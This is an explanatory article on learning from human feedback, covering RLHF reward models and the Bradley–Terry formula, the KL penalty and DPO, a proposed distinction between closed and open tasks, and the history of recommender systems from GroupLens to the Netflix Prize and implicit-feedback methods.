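# Learning human preferences from feedback in closed and open-world tasks

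## How a system learns a goal from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people's reactions to a system's behaviour define its goal. Feedback means any human signal used in training, such as a star rating, a click, a correction or a choice between two answers. Recommender systems, which pick films or posts for a user, learn from feedback, as do the language models behind chat assistants. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains one model to predict which behaviour people will prefer, then trains a second model to behave in ways that the first model scores highly.

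The older alternative is to write the goal down as a formula, which works when success is easy to measure, but often it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The formula would have to take the robot's sensor readings and return a high number for a well-scrambled egg, and it is far from clear how to construct it. A rough substitute is easier to write, but the robot may then satisfy the formula without doing what the person wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem for household robots and for cars in city traffic.

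Most people could watch two attempts at scrambling an egg and point to the better one. Feedback methods rely on people's ability to recognise good behaviour even when they can't specify it. The person giving feedback doesn't need to be able to perform the task either. Christiano and colleagues used human judgements of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

### Policy, reward function and reward model

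A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or words, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, and training adjusts the policy to make that number as high as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is "heater on below 70, off at 70 or above". At the start of training, the thermostat switches more or less at random and the temperature swings. Over many trials, reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the switching pattern that collects the most reward.

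That reward function fits on one line. When nobody can write a reward function by hand, a reward model is used instead. This is a reward function learned from human feedback, usually a second neural network. In principle a person could score everything the machine does, but Christiano and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model needs human judgements on only a small sample of behaviour and can then score the rest automatically.

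For a language model, the situation is a prompt (the text the model must respond to) and the action is the whole answer. The reward model takes the prompt and answer together and returns a single number. In the standard set-up, the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there is no equivalent of the room warming up.

### What each kind of feedback conveys

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every form of feedback as a choice. The person picked one option from a set, so that option probably has a higher reward than the others. The set of options differs from one form of feedback to another, and the learner sometimes has to guess it.

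| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores a single behaviour, with stars or a thumb up or down | The behaviour was better or worse than some standard in the person's head |
| Logged choice | Picks one of several items on a screen, for his or her own purposes | The picked item suited the person better than the others on the screen |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | This way of doing it beats the other ways the person could have chosen |
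| Comparison | Judges which of two behaviours is better | The preferred behaviour has the higher reward |
| Correction | Alters what the system did or is doing | The altered behaviour beats the original |

Jeon and colleagues work through a small example in which a robot crosses a grid with a rug on it. The reward might depend on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal square. Suppose a person compares two paths and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The learner can discard every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. A demonstration lets the learner also discard reward functions in which the goal is bad or a dirty rug is good, because the person could have stopped short of the goal or grazed the rug and did neither. A correction to the robot's path is nearly as informative, but it provides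 no information about the goal, because every correction available to the person still ended there.

Switching a robot off is also a form of feedback. The person could have let it continue, so the learner can infer that stopping then had a higher reward than what the robot was about to do.

Logged choices are plentiful because people make them anyway. Lambert gives the example of the image generator Midjourney, which offers several pictures for each request. The company records which one the user selects and uses the record for training. Demonstrations are more informative but harder to provide. Kaufmann and colleagues note that they require someone who can do the task well, that a system learning from them has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often do not act in the way they would want a machine to act.

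Much of the work on RLHF asks people to compare behaviours rather than rate them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. A rating depends on each person's own standard, which they may apply unevenly, whereas in a comparison the other behaviour serves as the standard. However, each comparison carries little information. Some data-collection forms ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert, developers commonly discard the strength and train only on which answer was preferred.

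### From comparisons to numbers

A comparison says which of two behaviours won. Training a policy requires a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every option has a hidden strength and that the stronger option wins more often, though not always. If A has strength s(A) and B has strength s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

An option three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so let each strength be the exponential of a reward: s = exp(r). The formula becomes

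P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. At a difference of zero it gives one half. For large positive differences it approaches one, and for large negative differences zero.

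If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has a reward of 1.0, the formula gives exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. If A's reward were 4.0, the difference would be 3 and the prediction about 95 in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. For video clips, they add up the rewards of all the moments in each clip and put the two totals into the formula.

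Lambert describes the model as a useful approximation of human preferences, not a law of nature. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) still uses the same formula to define human preference, with rewards that depend on both the prompt and the answer.

The final expression depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 100 to both gives A 102 and B 101, but the difference is still 1.0 and the probability is still 0.73. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of the reward scale, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and a positive reward does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert notes that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

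*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. So comparing two recipes with each other, and two poems with each other, does not settle whether the better recipe should score higher than the better poem. Developers choose the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers behind InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, shifted the rewards so that answers written by their human labellers averaged zero.

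Multiplying the rewards, however, changes the predicted probability. Doubling them to 4.0 and 2.0 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88. The gap between the rewards therefore indicates how reliably people pick one answer over the other.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model starts with arbitrary scores, and training has to bring its predictions into line with the recorded choices. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for each comparison

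loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over the whole dataset. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 and a person who preferred A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Had the person preferred B, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would be about 1.31. Each training step adjusts the network to widen the gap in favour of whichever answer the person preferred. The push on the gap is proportional to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice: 0.27 in the first case, 0.73 in the second. Confident mistakes cause large adjustments, while comparisons that the model already predicts well cause small ones.

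The method needs some adjustments to handle real human judgements. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case they discarded the pair. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%, however large the gap in predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, so that the time spent reading each prompt was spread over more options. With four options, the formula has four exponentials in its denominator instead of two.

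For text, the reward model is usually a language model with its final layer changed to output a single score at the end of the answer instead of predicting the next word. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) uses this set-up. Starting from a language model matters because learning which text people like requires first understanding the text.

### The training loop

RLHF combines these parts. For a language model, it starts with a policy that already writes fluent text and, in the recipe that became standard with InstructGPT, has also been trained on roughly 10,000 example answers. The loop then runs as follows.

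1. The current policy produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people record which they prefer. Lambert puts the amount in the InstructGPT-style recipe at about 100,000 comparisons.
2. Developers fit the reward model to those comparisons with the loss above.
3. The policy answers further prompts, about 100,000 in the same recipe, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
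4. Where the budget allows, people compare answers from the improved policy, developers refit the reward model on the larger dataset, and training continues.

Christiano and colleagues ran the first three steps in parallel, so the reward model kept receiving new comparisons while the policy was still learning. Ziegler and colleagues tried one version in which they collected all the comparisons before training the policy, and another in which they kept collecting them during training and retrained the reward model 19 times.

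A reward model allows a small number of human choices to guide much more training. For a task of continuing a story in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices, then trained the policy on two million continuations scored by the reward model. Because human time is scarce, some systems also select which pairs to show people. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

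### The penalty for drifting from the starting policy

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want, and the reward model's score is one. Over-optimisation is training so hard on a proxy that its score rises while the real quality falls. To guard against it, developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it began. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting policy. The policy then trains on

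R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2.0 and training has raised its probability from 1% to 4%. The ratio is 4, its logarithm is about 1.39, and with β at 0.5 the penalty is about 0.69, which leaves 1.31. If the probability had stayed at 1%, the penalty would be zero. Averaged over the answers that the policy gives, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Hence the usual name, KL penalty. In words, the policy should earn as much reward as it can, and must pay for every departure from its old habits.

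Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy producing the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, since that model learned from text much like the starting policy's. In their story task, the penalty also helped define the goal, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

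How much β matters is easiest to see from the policy that would be best under the penalised reward, which has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. Return to answers A and B with rewards 2.0 and 1.0, and suppose they are the only two possible answers and the starting policy gives them equally often. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time, exactly as often as people prefer it. With β at 0.5 the figure is 88%, and with β at 0.1 it is above 99.99%. A small β turns a mild human preference into a near-certain choice. Adding a constant to both rewards again has no effect, because Z(x) absorbs it.

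*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves this equation for the rewards, expressing them in terms of the best policy's probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning step. Developers now use both methods, which rest on the same assumption about how people choose.

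## What separates a closed task from an open one

The loss for fitting a reward model is the same whether people compare backflips, summaries or ways of tidying a kitchen, but these tasks differ in how much the model can learn from the comparisons about what people care about. For some tasks but not others, a designer can state in advance which situations will come up and what counts as doing well. Database researchers, decision theorists and roboticists have each made a version of this distinction, and a definition suited to human feedback can borrow from all three.

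### Databases with no gaps

The closed-world assumption, which comes from work on databases, treats anything the database does not imply as false. Reiter (1977) explained it in *On Closed World Data Bases* with an airline's records, which list only the flights the airline runs. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities.

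Reiter illustrates the closed-world assumption with a school of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the teachers who do not teach B are c and d. Without it, no teacher qualifies, because the database does not state that c or d does not teach B, and records of them teaching B might be missing. To answer every question of this kind, someone would have to enter all eight pairs in which the teacher does not teach the student. Leaving those pairs out saves a lot of work, but it assumes complete knowledge of the subject. Reiter thought this assumption was justified in most applications.

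The assumption can also contradict the database itself. Suppose the only entry is that Ann or Bob has the key. The database doesn't prove that Ann has it or that Bob has it, so the rule makes both claims false, which contradicts the entry.

Reward models have a related problem, because they score even behaviours unlike any that people compared, and users can't tell from the score alone whether it is well supported or a guess. The parallel is loose, since a database treats a missing fact as false, whereas a neural network extrapolates in ways that are hard to predict. But in both cases the user gets a definite answer when it should be "unknown".

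### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage ran into the same difficulty in his theory of rational choice. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Three acts and two possible states of the egg give six outcomes, and the cook can consider every one before choosing.

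Nobody can do that for a whole life. Savage called the idea "utterly ridiculous" and thought that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human powers. People instead reason about a small world, a description that leaves out some of the larger world's distinctions. If the cook cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, the small world has two states, rotten or good, and the world of the whole dozen has 4,096. The small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of those without distinguishing between them.

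The simplification is harmless only if the neglected distinctions don't matter. In Savage's example, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the bathing suit, but would choose the racket if she learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. A learner that recorded only "bathing suit preferred to racket" would be right about her choice but would still buy the wrong thing for a picnic away from water. Savage's remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully, as a swim with friends or an afternoon on a beach with a useless racket. That works when someone knows which details to add. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world, and suspected that choosing one depended on judgement and experience.

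He also saw that consistency inside a small world is not enough, because its probabilities and utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) may not match those of the larger world. He called a small world that satisfies his axioms of consistent choice a pseudo-microcosm, or a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also match. By analogy, people can give perfectly consistent feedback on a task whose boundaries are drawn in the wrong place.

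Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later economists forgot this restriction, and compares their mistake to one in geometry. Greek geometers could have measured the angles of triangles on the ground and found that they added up to very nearly 180 degrees. The result fails for large enough triangles because the earth is round. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way around from each other, has angles that add up to 270 degrees. The local measurements were correct, and more of them would not have revealed the problem unless they were extremely precise.

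A closed task can be extremely hard. The rules of chess determine every legal position and result, but no player can examine them all. Binmore counts any game as a small world almost by definition, yet Savage lists chess among the things that nobody can fully plan, because they are talking about different kinds of difficulty.

### Worlds that change without warning

Savage distinguished small worlds from large ones in writing about decisions. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) applies the distinction to learning, where a large world is one in which the learner does not know or anticipate everything about the situation that might be relevant. Researchers in open-world learning try to build systems that can learn under these conditions.

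Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, considers an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. It enters a new region, where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course and chemicals near a volcanic vent degrade its batteries. In the task Langley defines, a system has expertise that works in some range of environments, and limited experience of one where sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse. It must work out when the changes happened and how to revise its expertise. Langley doubts that ordinary reinforcement learning will work, because it can need millions of runs and the vehicle may not survive many.

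Most of his examples concern the physical surroundings, but he also includes changes to what counts as success, such as when the priority of collecting samples shifts or the organisers of a race change its rules. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal et al., 2024) likewise focuses on structurally unexpected changes, and distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. The terminology is not settled. *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) separates partially open worlds from fully open ones and argues that only fully open ones can test intelligence rather than skill at particular problems.

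Langley's vehicle has a mission, and he assumes that someone can tell whether it is succeeding. We can't assume this for a system that learns from human feedback, because the feedback is its only information about what success means. A definition of closed and open tasks for such systems therefore has to cover the people who give the feedback as well as the environment.

### Four conditions for a closed task

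A task is closed if it meets all four of these conditions, and open if at least one of them fails.

- **Coverage.** The feedback includes the situations the system will meet and the behaviours it will try. Langley's vehicle loses coverage when it leaves the coast. A policy can also lose it without going anywhere, if training leads it to behave in ways that nobody has judged.
- **Complete criteria.** Everything that matters for success makes a difference somewhere in the feedback. In the grid example from Jeon and colleagues, both paths reached the goal, so the comparison gave no information about the goal's value.
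- **Assessable outcomes.** The person giving feedback can see and understand what they are judging. Someone who compares two medical answers without medical knowledge can judge the tone but perhaps not the dose.
- **Settled preferences.** The judges agree, their preferences hold still, and the system cannot change them.

Strictly speaking, no real task is closed, because two people will disagree about some backflip and no dataset contains every situation. "Closed" is an idealisation, like "flat". In practice, a departure from the ideal matters when it could change which behaviour training rewards. Disagreement over a handful of clips probably won't change that, but a whole category of harm that never affected a comparison might.

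The distinction also becomes circular if people call a task closed because a method worked on it, since methods would then work on closed tasks by definition. The conditions are useful only if someone can check them without knowing how training turned out, by looking at what the judges saw, which situations the data contained and what the test left out.

The table applies the conditions to seven tasks. In chess and in coding against unit tests, a fixed rule or an automatic check scores the result, so for these two tasks the table shows whether that score would meet the same conditions.

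| Task | Coverage | Complete criteria | Assessable outcomes | Settled preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | Yes: the rules score every finished game | Yes: only the result counts | Yes: the result is plain from the board | Yes: neither player can alter the rules | Closed |
| Simulated backflip | Yes, if people keep judging new attempts during training | Nearly: little matters beyond how the flip looks | Yes: a short clip shows the movement | Yes: people broadly agree on what a backflip is | Closed |
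| Predicting film ratings | Mostly: test ratings resemble the training ratings | Yes: the rating is itself the target | Yes: the person has normally seen the film | Yes: the recorded ratings no longer change | Closed |
| Short-video feed | Partly: new videos arrive constantly, and unshown ones get no response | No: later regret may leave no trace in the log | Partly: users can judge a clip, but hardly the effect of a year's viewing | No: tastes differ and drift, and the feed can shape them | Open |
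| Summarising an article | Partly: new subjects keep appearing | Mostly: accuracy, length and clarity can all decide a comparison | Depends on whether the judge has read and understood the article | Partly: readers want different details | Nearly closed for short news items, open for specialist texts |
| Coding against unit tests | Yes: the tests can score any program | No, if security and readability also matter | Yes for the test result, less so for the code | Yes, if the system cannot edit the tests | Closed as an exercise, open as software work |
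| Robot told to tidy a home | No: every home has different objects and habits | No: a child's drawing may look like waste paper | Partly: the resident may not see what went in the bin | No: members of a household disagree | Open |

Whether a task is closed or open can depend on how someone states the goal. Passing a set of tests is a closed task, while writing software that a company can maintain for ten years is an open one, even though the programmer may write much the same code for both. Even chess becomes open if the goal is to give a beginner an enjoyable game, because enjoyment varies from person to person and cannot be judged from the final position.

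### Recommendation is a mixed case

Recommender systems can have closed or open tasks. In a closed one, a company with a million film ratings might hide some of them and have a system predict the hidden ones. The ratings already exist, so the prediction can't change them. Each person is the only judge of their own taste, so disagreement between people does no harm. The score measures how well the system predicts the hidden ratings, which is the whole task.

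People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and the test's hidden ratings come from those films too. A system could be badly wrong about the films people avoided and still get an excellent score. The test meets the coverage condition for filling in the record, but not for deciding what to show next.

Once the predictions decide what appears on the screen, the other conditions weaken too. The system now affects which films people see, and therefore which ratings it receives, and over time it may affect what people like. The company may also replace ratings with engagement, meaning logged behaviour such as clicks and watch time, which leaves out whatever people value but don't show by clicking. The mathematics of prediction can stay the same. A lower prediction error is good evidence that a system has learned to reconstruct a record of people's tastes, but much weaker evidence that its recommendations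 serve them well.

### Three distinctions that look similar

The distinction between closed and open tasks is separate from the distinction between simulated and physical ones. The thermostat from the previous section is nearly closed even though it is physical, and a video feed that exists entirely in software is open. Simulation often makes coverage easier, since a designer can restart the simulator and generate as many situations as the budget allows. But Langley recommends simulators for studying open worlds too, because researchers can use them to introduce surprises on purpose.

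Being closed is also different from having a verifiable reward, which is one that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. Coding against unit tests has a verifiable reward, but it doesn't meet the condition of complete criteria when the real goal is secure, readable software. The backflip task was closed even though its reward came from human judgements.

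Paul Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015) draws the distinction closest to this one. In narrow value learning, a system learns a person's immediate aims, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. In ambitious value learning, it learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died. Christiano's distinction is about how much of a person's values the system should learn, while the four conditions are about whether the feedback is good enough for whatever it should learn. Ambitious learning seems open on any reading, because nobody can watch and assess the distant future. Narrow learning can also be open. Tidying a living room is a modest aim, but it fails most of the conditions in the table.

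### Costs, rewards and preferences

The move from closed to open tasks can also be traced partly through vocabulary. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as if they were the same thing. Costs belong to control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots, where success has a definite measure, like the energy a machine uses in one run. The term "reward" comes from experiments on animal behaviour, and reinforcement learning adopted it for a signal that steers a system towards a clearly defined goal. Preferences are people's rankings of options, and economists and philosophers have long argued about how to measure them and whether they can be measured at all.

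The difference has mathematical consequences. Engineers expect a cost or reward to be a function, which always gives the same number for the same action in the same situation. Preferences need not be so consistent. Lambert and colleagues point out that preferences drift as people have new experiences, and that the way a screen displays the options can influence the choice. Preferences may also be intransitive, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

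Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. No set of rewards can reproduce this, because it would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same reward and predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, which wrongly implies that people are indifferent.

Savage regarded such circles as mistakes. He wrote that whenever he found one in his own preferences, he felt uncomfortable and had no difficulty reversing one of the three choices. That is a reasonable policy for an individual with time to reflect, but it is less useful for a dataset, where the three choices may come from different people who never see each other's answers and have no reason to change their own.

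Lambert and colleagues see the primary risk of learning preferences for language models in the move from control to language, where notions of value are vaguer but the optimisation methods have stayed much the same. Their examples of earlier success include games, nuclear fusion reactors and fast-moving robots, all of which have a clear measure of performance. They also cite studies in which reward models agreed with human judgements only about 60 to 75% of the time, though we can't tell from that figure alone whether the models were poor or the people disagreed with each other.

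Their paper is a conceptual history and reports no experiments. It gives good reason to suspect that researchers carried assumptions from control to language without checking them, but it doesn't measure how much harm those assumptions did. The distinction between control and language also doesn't match the one between closed and open tasks. For example, correcting the spelling in a paragraph is a nearly closed language task, while driving through a crowded city is an open control task.

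### The non-transfer argument

If the conditions matter as much as this suggests, the record of success needs a second look. The sceptical case has four premises.

1. The well-known successes of learning from feedback came from tasks that met the four conditions, or researchers scored them in a way that hid any breach.
2. The methods depend on the conditions. When one fails, a policy can earn a high score from the reward model and still serve people badly.
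3. Open tasks break at least one condition, and many of the tasks people now want machines to do are open.
4. More feedback of the same kind does not restore a missing condition.

Successes on closed tasks, such as backflips and film ratings, therefore provide little evidence about how the methods will do on open tasks. Someone could accept this and still expect the methods to work on open tasks for other reasons.

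In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Sam Savage, Leonard Savage's son, defends small models against critics who think they have nothing to teach about large worlds. He argues that a paper aeroplane is a better start towards an airliner than a handsome plastic model that cannot fly, because the paper one obeys the same aerodynamics as the airliner. An accountant, he adds, must know that one and one make two, but must also watch for fraud. On this view, the backflip experiment established something that open tasks also need, namely that a network can recover a goal from comparisons, though this may be far from sufficient for them.

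A counterexample to premise 1 would be a system that learned from feedback and performed an open task well, as judged by a measure that would have detected failure. For a video feed, that might mean asking users a year later whether they were glad of the time they spent, and comparing them with similar people who had a different feed. A sceptic has to specify which measure would detect failure before seeing the result. Otherwise, the sceptic could dismiss any good result by claiming that the test was too lenient.

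An experiment could settle much of the question of how preference learning depends on these conditions. Researchers could remove one type of situation from the feedback, train the policy, and see how it behaves in that situation. If it did as well as a policy trained on the full data, and kept doing so as the gap in the feedback widened, coverage would matter less than the argument assumes. This could happen with language models, because they start with a lot of information about people that the comparisons did not supply. Similar experiments could hide a relevant fact from the judges or mix judges with opposed tastes.

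Premise 3 concerns the openness of the tasks. Its first half is true by definition, so only its second half can be refuted. One could try to refute it by showing that the breaches in a given job are too small to affect the outcome, or by dividing the job into closed parts. Leonard Savage thought that one could, without overwhelming difficulty, enlarge a small world until it satisfied his axioms, and engineers calculate the behaviour of an aircraft by breaking the problem into smaller ones. A home robot might learn to carry cups, fold towels and sort toys as separate closed tasks. But someone still has to decide which task applies to a child's drawing on the floor, and skill at folding towels doesn't help with that decision.

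A 2018 research proposal by Leike and colleagues, which Lambert and colleagues quote, disputes this premise. It claims that learning a reward model can work whatever the user's preferences or ethical outlook, provided that people can supply enough feedback. But suppose judges who cannot check the facts prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 70% of the time. The standard error of the estimated rate is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.5 with 10,000. The extra data makes the estimate of the judges' mistake more precise but brings the system no closer to the right answer.

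The reply is weaker when the problem is coverage. If people can recognise and judge the missing situations, collecting comparisons there fills the gap, and whether those comparisons count as "feedback of the same kind" is partly a question of wording. A fair test would increase the number of comparisons while keeping the judges, the form of the question and the information on the screen the same, and would measure the outcome independently. If the failures shrank towards zero, premise 4 would be false for that task.

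## What recommender systems learned from ratings and clicks

Recommender systems have learned from human feedback for more than thirty years and provide much of the evidence that such learning works. Over that time, their task shifted from predicting ratings, which is nearly closed, to deciding what a person sees next, which is open.

### Neighbours with similar tastes

*Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg and colleagues, 1992) gave collaborative filtering its name. It described Tapestry, a mail and news system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that let readers attach notes to messages and filter their own mail by other people's notes. A reader could ask for only the messages that a certain colleague had marked as interesting. Readers had to know whose judgement to trust, because the system did no learning of its own. That is realistic in an office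 but not among thousands of strangers.

GroupLens automated that step for Usenet, a public network of discussion groups. In *GroupLens* (1994), Resnick and colleagues asked readers to rate articles from 1 to 5 and calculated the correlation between each pair of readers' past ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two people's ratings rise and fall together, and −1 means that they move in opposite directions. The prediction for a new article starts from the reader's own average and adds what the others thought of it, weighted by correlation:

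prediction = own average + Σ w(v) · (v's rating − v's average) / Σ |w(v)|,

where v runs over the other readers and w(v) is v's correlation with the reader in question. Suppose Ana's ratings average 3. Ben, whose correlation with her is 0.8, gave an article 5 against his average of 4. Carl, whose correlation with her is −0.4, gave it 2 against his average of 3. Ben contributes 0.8 × 1 and Carl contributes −0.4 × −1, a total of 1.2. Dividing by 0.8 + 0.4 gives 1, so the prediction for Ana is 4. Carl's low rating raises it, because he and Ana usually disagree.

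Subtracting each person's average rating partly corrects for strict and generous raters. But the correlation between two people's ratings is unreliable when they have rated few of the same items. With only three items in common, their ratings can correlate perfectly by chance.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then mostly posted DVDs to its customers, offered a million dollars to anyone who could cut the error of its own prediction system, Cinematch, by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by some 480,000 customers, and held back another 2.8 million for the test. The error measure was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

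RMSE = √( average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² ).

If a system predicts 4.1, 2.5 and 3.0 stars and the actual ratings are 5, 2 and 3, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.25 and 0, and the RMSE is about 0.59. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small ones with the same total.

Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the final test, which put the target at 0.8572. Netflix showed teams their scores on only half of the withheld ratings and used the other half to choose the winner, so that nobody could win by tuning entries to the public leaderboard. In 2009 it awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, for an RMSE of 0.8567. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched that figure to four decimal places but submitted its entry twenty minutes later.

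Three years of work by thousands of teams reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star. The contest was a very well-run exercise in prediction because Netflix fixed the measure in advance, kept the test ratings secret and let anyone compete.

### Matrix factorisation

The method that did most to lower the error was matrix factorisation. Simon Funk, a contestant, popularised it in a blog post in 2006, and Koren, Bell and Volinsky explained it in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). Picture the ratings as a table with a row for every customer and a column for every film. Netflix's table had about 8.5 billion cells, and customers had filled in barely 1.2% of them. Matrix factorisation estimates the rest by giving each customer and each film a short list of numbers, called factors. The predicted rating is

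r̂ = μ + b(customer) + b(film) + p · q.

Here μ is the average of all ratings. One b term measures how generously the customer rates, and the other measures how well liked the film is. The term p · q multiplies each of the customer's factors by the film's matching factor and adds the results.

For example, ratings might average 3.6 stars overall, with one customer rating 0.2 below that average and one film rated 0.4 above it. With two factors, the customer's might be (0.8, −0.5) and the film's (1.0, 0.6). Their dot product, p · q, is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the predicted rating is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 4.3 stars. If the customer gives the film 5, the error is 0.7, and a training step adjusts each of these numbers slightly to reduce it. A penalty on large factors keeps the system from memorising the ratings it has seen.

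Nobody decides what the factors stand for. One may separate serious films from silly ones, and another may have no obvious meaning. With 50 factors for each customer and each film, about 25 million numbers replace a table of 8.5 billion cells. One customer's ratings can now help predict another's even if the two have rated no films in common.

Netflix never deployed the complete winning entry, a blend of hundreds of models. Amatriain and Basilico wrote in a company blog post, *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* (2012), that Netflix used two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, but that the further gains in accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then many customers were streaming, and the company could see what they played, when they stopped and what they skipped.

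### From stars to clicks and minutes

Few people rate much of what they watch, but everyone leaves a record of what they watched. Researchers call these records implicit feedback. They do not clearly show dislike, because a person who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), dealt with this by splitting each observation in two. For television viewing, they set a person's preference for a programme to 1 if the person had watched it and 0 if not. They then attached a confidence to that preference,

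c = 1 + α × (number of times watched),

and fitted the factors so that errors on high-confidence entries cost more. With α at 40, the value they used, a programme watched once has a confidence of 41 and one watched three times has 121. An unwatched programme counts as a dislike with a confidence of only 1. The researchers knew that viewing is a loose sign of liking. Television sets stay on after the programme that someone chose has ended, so they gave less weight to whatever followed on the same channel.

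*BPR: Bayesian Personalized Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle et al., 2009) changed the training target to the order of items, which is all a recommender needs to get right. The model is trained on pairs of items, one that the person chose and one that they didn't. Apart from the penalty on large factors, the loss for each pair is the one developers later used to fit reward models, with the chosen item treated as the preferred one. But the algorithm forms these pairs itself, so the person never compared the two items and may never have seen the one they didn't choose.

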